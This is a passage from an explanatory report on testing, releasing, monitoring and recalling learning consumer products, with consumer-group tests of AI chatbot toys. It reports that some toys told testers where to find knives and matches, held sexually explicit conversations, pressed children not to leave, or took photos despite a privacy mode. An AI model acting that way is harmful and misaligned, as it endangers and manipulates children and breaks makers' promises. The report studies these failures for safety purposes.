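of a total budget δ, after setting aside a small part to check the reference method. The shares shrink quickly enough that they never add up to more than δ, however many updates follow. If the smoke alarm's maker allowed a total risk of 5%, the first update would get about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%.

Later updates need stronger evidence, but the number of paired fires required rises slowly. With the same margin and rate of disagreement as before, the first update would need about 4,400, the tenth about 10,900 and the hundredth about 17,200. Balachandran proposes a similar schedule for a series of updates, but ZayxShawn's guarantee covers each update separately, so errors can still add up across updates.

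Sun and colleagues freeze each proposed version before generating new test data, so nobody can adapt the version to the test. They then require its error rate to stay below a fixed limit in every simulated scenario. Because the limit does not depend on the previous version, it cannot loosen from one update to the next. In 20 runs of ten updates each, an AI model proposed changes to the software that decides on new app features. The rate of false launches reached 18.3% without checks but stayed at or below 4.4% with this method. With the method, the software still had 96% of the ability to spot useful features that the best valid updates would have given it.

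The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the tester simulates. It would suit a vacuum's route planning, since a computer can generate thousands of new home layouts overnight. Realistic fires are harder to generate, so a smoke alarm maker will probably have to reuse its recordings. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method for controlling the error over a whole series of updates tested on the same cases. In its experiments, the share of accepted changes that were not real improvements fell from as much as 20.7% to zero, and final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

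### Learning with a built-in safety test

A laboratory cannot test what a thermostat learns in each home, but the thermostat could run a test itself. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes learning algorithms, called Seldonian, that accept a change only if it passes a statistical safety test.

Suppose a thermostat learns how far it can turn down the heating at night, and its maker decides that the bedroom may fall below 16 degrees on at most 5% of nights. Suppose too that the thermostat can calculate from its records how cold the room would have become under different settings. It would then proceed as follows:

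1. It divides its recorded nights into two separate sets.
2. It uses one set to choose new settings that save energy and seem likely to pass the safety test.
3. It uses the other set to calculate an upper bound on the share of nights that would be too cold.
4. If the bound is at most 5%, it adopts the new settings. Otherwise it reports "no solution found" and keeps the old ones.

The second set gives a fair test because it wasn't used to choose the settings. If the bedroom doesn't get cold on any of 59 test nights, we can be 95% confident that the share of nights with a cold bedroom is at most 5%. The rule of three, an approximation, gives 60 nights.

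The guarantee has the form

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where D is the recorded data, a(D) is the result the algorithm returns, and g measures how far that result exceeds the safe limit. In words, the algorithm returns an unsafe result with probability at most δ. The maker only has to say what counts as unsafe and how much risk to allow. It doesn't need to know in advance which settings are safe, but the old settings must be, because the thermostat falls back on them.

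Thomas and colleagues tested the Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. It learned how much insulin to recommend before meals and was required not to make episodes of dangerously low blood sugar more common. An ordinary learning algorithm that was penalized for each episode still often made them more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

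A 5% risk may be reasonable for one person but not for a mass-produced product. If 100,000 thermostats each ran the test once, up to 5,000 of them could be expected to adopt unsafe settings. To reduce that expected number to one at most, each thermostat would need about 225 test nights instead of 59. If it learned new settings every month, it would also have to split the allowed risk across the updates and run new test nights for each one.

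The nights are not independent either, because a cold spell can last a week. Mild weather on 59 spring nights also provides very little evidence about how the thermostat will perform in January. Some Seldonian algorithms rely on statistical approximations, so Thomas and colleagues call them "quasi-Seldonian". Their framework does not address harms that nobody thought to define, so a thermostat with a limit only on cold could still overheat a baby's room.

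The method is harder to use with a model that somebody else trained. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can guarantee its own results but cannot regulate an existing third-party model. A toy maker could still run the safety test on a supplier's new chatbot and reject it if it failed, but could not use the method to search for a safer version.

A supplier could build the test into its training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) does this for language models by limiting the expected harmfulness of their replies. Because that is an average, a toy's chatbot could pass even if one reply among thousands of harmless ones explained how to light the stove. A toy maker would need a separate limit on how often the most dangerous replies occur. To show that they occur less than once in 10,000 conversations,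 it would again need about 30,000 conversations without such a reply.

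## How are updates released, watched and withdrawn?

An update that passes every laboratory test still has to work in homes the maker has never seen, so a careful maker releases it in steps. First, the new model runs in the background in some homes while the old one stays in control. Then the maker switches a small share of units to the new model and watches them before updating the rest. If something goes wrong, the maker stops the release and usually restores the old version.

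### Running the new model silently

Engineers call the silent step shadow mode. In a robot vacuum, the old and new recognition models receive the same camera pictures. The vacuum acts on the old model's decisions and only records the new model's, so the new model's mistakes cannot hurt anyone. The maker then studies the pictures on which the models' decisions differed, including pictures of floors, pets and clutter that were missing from laboratory tests.

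Shadow mode works less well when a decision affects what happens next. If the new model would have turned left at the sofa but the old one goes right, the vacuum never reaches the places the left turn would have led to. A talking toy has this problem after a single sentence, because the child responds to what the old chatbot said. Shadow mode therefore tests the new chatbot one reply at a time and misses failures that develop over a long conversation.

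Running the old and new models together also reveals little about rare dangers. Suppose 1 home in 400 has a fire each year, and 10,000 smoke alarms run both models for a month. If each alarm meets 20 clouds of steam or cooking smoke in that time, the maker collects 200,000 harmless events but only about two fires. That is plenty of data on false alarms, but the maker still needs the laboratory's test fires because it learns almost nothing about missed fires from two cases.

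### Delivering the right file

The new model has to reach each unit safely before the unit can switch to it. UL 5500, a voluntary standard, covers this step, and CPSC's *Internet of Things (IoT) / Connected Products* page lists it among the standards for connected products. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Helping Safeguard Devices From Cybersecurity Attacks* (2022), the product must check who is sending the update and whether they are authorized to send it, and the sender must encrypt the update. These rules make it harder for an attacker to pose as the maker.

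If the update file is corrupt or the connection fails, the product must return to its old software, enter a fail-safe condition or try again. Meanwhile, it must comply with the safety standard for its product type. A smoke alarm should return to its old software, because an alarm that shuts down cannot warn anyone of a fire.

UL's *Standard for Safety for Remote Software Updates* (UL 5500, 2018) covers software that affects safety and whether that software suits the hardware, but excludes how the maker develops the software, whether a connection is available, and consumer privacy. The standard can therefore help a product install the file that the maker intended, but it does not establish that the model in the file works well. A fire-detection model that misses twice as many fires as the old one could still arrive properly encrypted and install without error, so the maker needs its own plan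 for withdrawing such a model.

### How many units should get it first?

The size of the first release determines which faults it can reveal. If a fault strikes each unit with probability p per month, the chance of at least one event in N unit-months (one unit-month is one product in use for one month) is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

For a fault that strikes 1 in 10,000 units a month, this gives:

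| Release | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units for a week | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10,000 units for a month | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 units for a month | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 units for a month | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 units for a month | 100 | Practically certain |

Suppose a faulty update causes about one event per 10,000 units each month. A maker that updates a million units at once and takes a month to notice the fault will cause about 100 events. If it instead runs the update on 10,000 units in the first month and 100,000 in the second, it will cause about 11, even if it notices nothing until the end of the second month.

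The maker can collect 30,000 unit-months from 30,000 units in one month or from 10,000 units in three. One month is long enough to look for a fault that can appear on the first day. But if the danger comes from what a thermostat learns over a winter, the maker has to monitor units through a winter, no matter how many it updates.

These figures assume that the maker hears about every event. If only one owner in ten reports an event, the maker needs about 300,000 unit-months for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. A single report also may not show that the update caused the fault, because the old version may have had it too. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 events per 10,000 unit-months, the maker needs about 100,000 unit-months. It would expect 10 events at the old rate and 20 at the new one, and could treat 16 or more as a warning. That rule would catch a doubling 84% of the time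 and give a false warning about 5% of the time.

The maker should choose the first units at random, because volunteers tend to like new gadgets and may have newer phones and better Wi-Fi than other owners. A random choice also leaves a fair comparison group on the old version, so that a cold spell, for example, affects both groups alike. A random 10,000 homes would include about 20 with the glossy floors that defeat the vacuum's stair sensor in the earlier example, whereas a laboratory may have none.

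In September 2014 Nest sent new software to its Wi-Fi-connected smoke alarms over two weeks to reduce false alarms from steam (Rogers, 2014, *New 2.0 software for Nest Protect*). Two weeks is long enough to find out that an alarm goes off during every shower. But at one fire per 400 homes a year, even 100,000 homes with the alarm would have only about ten fires in that time, far too few to show a small loss of sensitivity.

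### What can the maker watch?

Once the new model is in control, the maker can follow several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Example from a robot vacuum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The camera's pictures are darker than those in training | Unfamiliar pictures may cause no mistakes |
| Outputs | The model recognises far fewer pets than before | The new answers may be right |
| Overrides | The stair circuit stops the wheels more often, or owners press "stop" more often | Nobody counts a danger that neither the circuit nor the owner noticed |
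| Complaints | Owners write that the vacuum bumps into the cot | Most owners do not write |
| Injuries | Someone trips over a vacuum that has fallen downstairs | They are rare, and the harm has already happened |

Overrides are often the most useful signal because they are common and each one marks a near-accident. If 10,000 vacuums each approach the stairs ten times a day, and the circuit that stops them fails once in 100,000 approaches, about one vacuum falls each day. If an update makes them approach the stairs 20% more often, the maker can count 20,000 extra approaches on the first day. Falls would rise only from 1 to 1.2 a day, and the maker would need more than five months of perfect reporting to be reasonably sure of the increase.

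### How drift detectors work

The first units may behave well and then get worse as their surroundings change. A drift detector compares recent data with the baseline and warns the maker when the difference is too large. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts the data into groups:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here p is each group's share in the baseline and q its recent share. If a camera's pictures were 10% dark, 60% medium and 30% bright at the baseline and are now 30%, 50% and 20%, the index is 0.28. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift. In this case, the pictures may be darker only because the days are shorter in December.

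Other detectors add up small excesses over time. One of them, the cumulative sum, is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}+x_t-k)$$

where x is, say, the number of complaints in week t, and k is slightly above the normal number. Suppose complaints average 10 a week, the maker sets k at 12, and the detector gives a warning when S passes 15. If the average rises to 15 complaints, S grows by about 3 a week, so the warning comes after five or six weeks. The maker might otherwise have dismissed every one of those weeks as slightly unlucky.

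Neither calculation measures harm directly. The index can rise when the model is working well in dark rooms, and stay flat when the model has become dangerous. For instance, a new kind of sofa foam might smoulder and produce the same sensor readings as steam. The readings would look normal, but some that were once correctly ignored should now set off the alarm.

To catch that, the maker would have to know which readings came from fires. If the alarm mistakes a smouldering fire for steam and stays silent, its log shows steam and a correct decision to ignore it. The maker can't rely on the model's confidence to find the mistake, since the model may be confidently wrong. The maker learns of the mistake only if someone reports the fire, and the alarm may have burned by then.

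Feedback from owners is also one-sided. They complain when a smoke alarm goes off over toast, but have no reason to complain about one that would fail to sound in a fire if they have never had a fire. A maker that retrained its model on complaints alone would make the alarm less likely to sound. It could check for this by buying back alarms from randomly chosen homes and testing them with real smoke. If it tested 60 alarms and all of them passed, the rule of three would suggest that fewer than about 5% of the alarms in homes would fail.

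### Privacy in the home

When a maker monitors its products, it also collects information about the people who live with them. UL Standards & Engagement points out that a burglar could use even a refrigerator's record of door openings to work out that the owners are on holiday. Pictures from a vacuum's camera or a child's conversations with a toy are much more sensitive.

The maker often needs only totals. A vacuum can count its stops at the stairs and send the count once a day with its model version. That would be enough to notice the 20% increase but not to explain it. Engineers could look for the cause by asking a few dozen owners for permission to collect pictures.

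Makers can hide individual answers by adding random noise, but this works badly for rare faults. In one old method, each product sends its true answer half the time and a random yes or no otherwise. Nobody can tell what happened in a particular home, but the maker can estimate the share of all products with the fault. With a million products, the typical error is about 9 per 10,000, so a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 would be too rare to detect reliably.

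Total counts are not enough to monitor talking toys, because a count of blocked replies leaves out the bad replies that the filter let through. The maker can check the chatbot without listening to real children by running its own test conversations every day, through the same supplier, instructions and filter that the toys use. These tests will miss some of what real children say, but they don't intrude on anyone's privacy and can reveal an unannounced change of model within a day.

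A reasonable default is for products to send totals and keep recordings at home, where newer recordings soon overwrite them. The case for collecting more is strongest when the possible injury is severe and cannot be detected from totals.

### Widening the release or going back

The maker should write its rules for widening, pausing or stopping a release before the release begins, for the same reason that it sets pass marks before a test. For the vacuum, the maker could widen the release after 30,000 unit-months without a fall, pause it if approaches to the stairs exceed 20 a day, and stop it at once if the stair circuit ever fails to act.

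Reversing an update is easiest if each product keeps the old model in its memory. Even then, the old model may be unable to read the map or schedule that the new one has saved, and restoring it also restores its security holes. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may have retired the old version. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its GPT-4o update, although it controlled both versions.

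If the old version is dangerous too, the maker can switch off the affected feature or restrict where the product works. In 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found that its vehicles might drive at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving while it developed new software, according to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. A vacuum maker could similarly keep its vacuums off upper floors until it had a fix.

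None of these measures reaches a product that is offline. If 1% of a million vacuums never receive the repair, the fault in the table above will still occur about once a month among them.

### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose a robot vacuum falls downstairs on Monday and injures someone, installs an update on Tuesday, and reaches an investigator on Friday. Because of the update, it may now stop at every staircase. Even without an update, it may have learned a new route since the accident. To reproduce the accident, the investigator needs to restore the vacuum to the state it was in on Monday.

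| Record | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which model made the decision |
| Settings and anything learned at home | How this unit differed from others with the same version |
| Recent inputs and outputs | What the sensors detected and what the product did |
| Update history, with installation times | Whether the product has changed since the accident |

With all four, the investigator can load Monday's model and map onto an identical vacuum, feed it the saved pictures and see whether it heads for the stairs again. A chatbot may answer differently each time, so the investigator also needs a record of the reply it gave and the instructions it had received.

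The product can limit what it stores by keeping only the last 30 seconds of data and saving them permanently only after a fall, a collision or an override. A smoke alarm should send a short record elsewhere while it can, because a fire may destroy the alarm. The maker should pause updates to any unit involved in an accident, because an update could erase the evidence.

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies to be able to describe a product's risks, related complaints and known accidents for ten years. For six years, they must also be able to name the supplier of any "software embedded into the product", a phrase that may not cover a chatbot running in a data centre. But they may keep personal data in the complaints register only as long as it is needed for an investigation, and for no more than five years, so it makes sense to store the technical record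 separately from the owner's name.

### Who has to be told?

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to "immediately inform" CPSC if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC's regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours, but normally allow a company up to ten working days to investigate first.

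The duty to report can arise before anyone gets hurt. If the first 10,000 vacuums stop avoiding the edges of stairs, the maker's own monitoring data may be enough to require a report. This could tempt a maker not to look at the data, but ignorance is a weak defence because the regulations treat a company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken reasonable care.

A maker that discovers a dangerous model and replaces it in an update labeled "general improvements" still has to report the fault to CPSC, unless it knows that the agency already has adequate information.

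In Europe, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and inform the authorities through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the company identifies the product and its supply chain and describes the risk or accident in an entry that the relevant national authorities can see at once. The company can add its own risk assessment, but the authorities may assess the risk differently. The guidelines also advise the company to monitor whether its corrective measure works and to change it if necessary.

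Products with their own EU safety law, such as toys and most Wi-Fi appliances, are subject to similar duties under that law instead of these. But manufacturers of all consumer products within the general regulation's scope must report accidents through the gateway. An accident means a death or a serious effect on someone's health, even a temporary one. A vacuum that falls downstairs and hits nobody has not caused an accident in this sense, although the fall may be good evidence that the product is dangerous.

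### Recalls carried out by software

The Nest Protect recall of 2014 is a household example of a recall by remote update. The CPSC notice did not mention an independent test of the repair, but the repair needed little testing because the update only switched off the wave feature.

Nest set itself a much stricter condition for bringing the feature back. It promised extensive testing and approval from safety agencies in the US, Canada and Britain, according to ACHR News' *Nest Issues Consumer Safety Notice* (2014). Green Building Advisor's *Nest Alarm Back on the Market* reported that the alarm later returned to shops without the feature, at $99 instead of $129. The stricter condition is sensible because a better wave detector needs many tests, while anyone can confirm that a feature is off.

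Some remote repairs also depend on owners to install them. CPSC's *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self Balancing Electric Skateboards Due to Crash Hazard* describes a remedy of new firmware that warns riders with a buzz. Owners of four models had to install it through an app. The company had received reports of four deaths.

Vehicles provide better evidence on whether a software repair works, because NHTSA sometimes investigates after a recall. In October 2025, media reports prompted it to open an inquiry into Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses. Waymo then told the agency that it had updated all the affected vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The old software could start driving again before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded in its stop sign.

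The incidents continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the update had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA's reason, given in *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, was that most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair date of 17 November 2025. The NTSB, a separate federal body that investigates accidents, is examining incidents from January 2026.

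*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The number of incidents after the update is also hard to interpret, because the vehicles may have met more buses or been watched more closely. To judge the update, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after it.

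A remote repair can reach almost all affected products, as it did in Tesla's recall of its Autopilot driver assistance system. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) as repaired by the end of 2025. Nearly 24,000 cars still lacked the repair two years after the recall.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked, after 20 crashes involving repaired cars and preliminary tests of its own. In one test with the driver-facing camera covered, the agency found that the update had not changed when warnings to the driver began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it. The agency also asked why Tesla had left other, apparently related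 updates out of the recall.

Some of these inquiries end well for the maker. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation into a loss of power steering in about 376,000 Teslas after the company sent a software repair.

European law leaves some doubt about whether a remote repair is a recall. The general regulation defines a recall as a measure "aimed at achieving the return of a product", and a vacuum can receive a new model overnight without leaving the house. But the regulation also mentions software updates among the things a company must provide when owners carry out a recall repair themselves. The distinction matters because a recall normally gives consumers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

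### Liability for learning and updates

Reporting and recalls protect other owners, but someone who has already been injured may want compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers such claims for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A vacuum placed on the market before then is generally still covered by the 1985 law, even if a faulty update arrives years later.

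The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs in the home or in the cloud, so the supplier of a toy's chatbot can be liable as well as the toy's maker. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for talking toys.

Under the 1985 law, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A vacuum maker could be liable for sending out a defective model or for failing to replace one that drift had made dangerous. The maker is not normally liable if it offered a fix that the owner did not install.

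The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is a model that no longer exists. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the maker can try to rebut this. A maker that has kept Monday's model and a record of the vacuum's last 30 seconds can at least show what happened.

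## What do tests of AI toys show?

Outside groups have tried these methods publicly on chatbot toys. They bought toys and questioned them in two successive years, in a few cases both before and after a repair. Most of the evidence comes from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has reported on dangerous toys for four decades. NBC News has also run tests.

### Three toys in 2025

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe PIRG's first tests of chatbot toys. PIRG bought four early examples to gauge the state of the market and look for problems:

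- Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the company FoloToy, with no stated age range;
- Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket that Curio sells for ages 3 to 12 (it has no connection with the chatbot of the same name);
- Miko 3, a $199 robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10;
- Robot MINI, a $97 plastic robot that could not stay online long enough for a full test.

The testers asked the other three toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They raised sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also asked about religion, told the toys they were leaving, and tried the parental controls.

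In short conversations, all three toys tended to avoid adult topics or refer the child to a grown-up, though Kumma often gave some information first. Grok and Miko 3, with the user's age set to 5, refused to answer most questions about dangerous objects, but Grok suggested looking in a kitchen drawer for plastic bags, and Miko 3 told the testers where to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave likely places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult.

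The long conversations showed much clearer differences between the toys. Grok still refused to discuss real weapons, even in a game about Norse warriors. Kumma discussed sex in increasingly explicit detail and introduced sexual topics that the testers had not mentioned. A filter that checked only the child's words would have missed those topics, so a toy also needs a check on its replies.

Miko 3 could hardly hold a long conversation because it normally forgot each exchange immediately. When a tester told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, he got no answer. In a special chat mode, it remembered things for a few exchanges. A short memory makes the robot less engaging, but it is one of the few fixed limits available to a talking toy, and it works whichever model supplies the replies. If an update gave Miko 3 a longer memory, the 2025 results would no longer be a good guide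 to its behaviour.

Some faults came from other parts of the product. The Miko 3 robot sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for older players, and began talking about the game. When the testers set a daily time limit of 30 minutes in the robot's phone app, the robot kept working past it because the limit applied only to part of the app.

Kumma's owner could also change how it behaved by choosing another company's model from a menu, a possibility that makers of ordinary products don't have to consider. The bear ran OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and the explicit conversations took place with that model. When the testers switched to a model from the company Mistral, Kumma explained step by step how to light a match, while adding that matches are for grown-ups. These examples don't establish which model was safer, because they concern different questions. But a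 laboratory that tested only the default model would not have assessed how the bear behaved with the others.

### The repair of Kumma

A day after PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's rules, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy then stopped selling all its AI toys, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Toys with AI inside* (November 2025). The National (2025) reported that, according to PIRG, the company later changed its bear after an internal safety audit.

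By December 2025 Kumma was back on sale. PIRG retested it and found it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. In PIRG's next annual tests, in November 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

This is the clearest case of a chatbot toy that improved after a repair, and the group that checked it had no stake in selling the bear. The improvement is also probably real, because the bear broke off the conversation, which requires some mechanism for detecting the problem. A toy could avoid a bad answer in a single test by chance.

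The retests cannot identify what now ends the conversations. OpenAI's suspension may have led FoloToy to use a different model, or the audit may have led to a stricter filter or new instructions for the old model. The difference will matter at the next update, because a separate filter may keep working when FoloToy changes the model, though it would still need testing. If the model itself has learned to end the conversations, replacing it could bring the fault back.

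### Seven toys in 2026

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys in 2026. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as the conversations continued. The $120 panda also listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as 3, suggested where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags, and offered to help look for the bags.

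The Ropet Kamomo robotic pet unexpectedly took photographs of a tester, even in "Minor Mode", which Ropet claims prevents new photographs. Like Miko's time limit, this safety feature did not work as its maker had promised, so testers should try such features after every update instead of relying on the description.

PIRG had tested at least four of the seven toys the year before. (It tested the Alilo bunny that year, but its 2025 report does not include that toy.) The table combines results from Murray and colleagues, Daily Voice, Giella (2026) and *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* with the makers' replies.

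| Toy | 2025 | Maker's response | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Told testers where to find knives and matches, and talked about sex at length | Suspended sales and changed the bear after an audit | Cut off inappropriate conversations |
| Alilo bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers | Announced a "rigorous and detailed review" | Gave explicit answers again |
| Miko 3 | Refused most dangerous questions, but sometimes discouraged testers from leaving | Said it was expanding its tests and strengthening its filters | Protested less when testers left, and let parents turn off the chatbot |
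| Curio's Grok | Refused most dangerous questions, but listened whenever it was on | Said it was working to address any concerns | Still listened whenever it was on |

The result for the Alilo bunny is more conclusive than the one for Kumma. PIRG called Alilo's repair "insufficient", and a single explicit conversation after the repair is enough to establish that, while no number of appropriate conversations could prove that Kumma will never fail again.

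The change in Miko 3 matters because the robot's earlier behaviour was not an obvious safety fault. In 2025 it told one tester that it would feel very sad if they left. When another tester said they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. Checking for forbidden topics would not have revealed either response. Testers found the behaviour by trying to end conversations, and they could repeat that test to check for an improvement.

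Makers have their own evidence, but outsiders can learn little from it. In NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, Miko said it uses its own conversational model, not a general one such as ChatGPT. It later told Newsweek that it beats leading general-purpose models on its internal child-safety tests, but this is an easy standard to beat because those models are mostly for adults. Miko also cited a certificate under COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy, but compliance with a privacy law is not evidence about what a robot tells a child. Its best evidence came from outside the company. Miko said PIRG's 2026 report had named it as having the most consistent guardrails.

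### Correct answers that do not belong in a toy

In November 2026, NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised as offering "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. The cat described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026). Other toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple". Tangermann reports that NBC reached almost identical conclusions in a similar investigation in 2025.

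Much of what the cat said about history was true. Its summary of the killing of Rohingya people in Myanmar, for instance, was broadly accurate and would suit an encyclopedia. A supplier could therefore replace the model with one that scores higher on factual questions and make the toy worse for a three-year-old. The maker needs pass marks suited to the child who will use the toy, and these may differ even within one product's age range, since a ten-year-old with history homework might reasonably ask about a war.

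NBC's testers, working separately from PIRG's, found similar faults, which supports PIRG's findings. *AI in the Toy Box*, a study by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also found unreliable performance across the toys it examined. It advises against AI toys for children aged 5 and under. These tests do not show whether toys in general became safer or more dangerous between 2025 and 2026, because the testers did not examine the same set of toys in both years.

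### How much can a few conversations establish?

PIRG's seven toys are a very small sample. The coalition that later wrote to Amazon found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone, and Murray and colleagues cite a count of over 1,500 AI toy companies in China. Even if PIRG had picked its seven at random, two failures would be compatible with a failure rate from about 4% to 71% among all AI toys.

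The testers were also adults who knew what they were looking for. PIRG acknowledges that a child is unlikely to bring up "kink" or ask the follow-up questions that its researchers did. The explicit conversations therefore show that Kumma could discuss such topics, but not how often a child would hear it do so. This limitation matters less for the other questions, since a five-year-old might well ask where to find matches. Safety testers also look for foreseeable misuse, and older siblings are likely to misuse a toy.

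PIRG's testers noticed that the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so they called their results a sample. A toy can easily look repaired by chance. Suppose a toy breaks down in 30% of long conversations, and testers hold three such conversations each year. If it fails in the first year and nobody changes anything, it still has a 34% chance of passing all three the next year. After 20 long conversations with no failure, a tester could be 95% confident only that the toy breaks down in less than about 14% of long conversations.

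By the rule of three, a maker would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a toy fails in no more than 1 in 1,000. At 20 minutes each, these would take 1,000 hours, so the maker would have to run most of them with a simulated child.

The two rounds were not a controlled comparison either, because over a year a maker may change the model, filter, instructions and app, while the testers think of new questions. PIRG could separate the effects of these changes only by testing the old version again, and that version may no longer exist.

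Evidence of injuries is even harder to find. Murray and colleagues cite at least 150,000 toy-related deaths and injuries treated in US emergency rooms each year among children aged 14 and younger, but that figure covers toys of every kind. If a child found matches by following a toy bear's directions, the hospital might record a burn without learning that the toy was involved. Teresa Murray of PIRG told NYPIRG (2025) that parents know at once when a toy breaks, but not necessarily when a chatbot says something they would not approve of. Effects on friendships or language could take years to appear. The tests are good evidence of hazards, but they cannot show how often children are harmed.

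### Shops and states respond

Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the Contixo cat from their online shops after NBC contacted them. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon first replied that sellers had to comply with the law. By 2 December, it was removing toys from unapproved brands (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*).

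According to the advocacy group Fairplay, the brands whose toys Amazon removed include Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo. Miko had done fairly well in PIRG's tests, while GoLabs and Alilo had done badly. Removing the better toys too is defensible as a precaution, because a good result last month does not show that a toy will be safe with next month's model. But it gives makers little reason to improve unless Amazon lets the better toys back in.

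Amazon says brands must now get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares this with the screening Amazon might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. But an approved brand can change its toy's chatbot overnight, whereas a life jacket stays much the same after it passes. Fairplay complained that Amazon's approval process was unclear. Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements. Neither company's statement mentions a new test after a model update.

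A shop could fix this without testing anything itself. It could require the maker to name the model, filter and instructions that a laboratory tested, and to submit new results before changing any of them. It would also need to buy toys occasionally to catch makers who don't comply.

Two states have gone further by passing temporary bans. California's four-year ban on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban on certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and younger starts on 22 February 2027. As Giella describes them, these laws pause sales instead of setting a test that a toy could pass, so whether to retest an updated toy will hardly be an issue until they expire. The European Union has chosen assessment over a ban, but its new toy regulation does not apply until August 2030.

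Updates could still complicate a ban. A maker might sell a robot with its chatbot switched off, then turn the chatbot on once a child has the robot. Whether that counts as selling a chatbot toy would depend on the law's definitions. Age labels are another weak point. The coalition found many Amazon listings that promoted toys for children as young as 3 but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

### Toys already in homes

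Removing a toy from a shop's website does not affect the ones people have already bought. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to warn the families who had bought them and offer refunds. The number of these families is unclear. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, in which 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering it, but this figure does not separate the two groups.

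The supplier of the model has more power over these toys than any shop, because it can cut off a maker's access and stop its model from answering through every toy at once, including toys sold years earlier. OpenAI requires companies that use its models to protect minors, and it enforced this rule by suspending FoloToy. But a maker can switch to another supplier, and Kumma's menu already offered a model from one.

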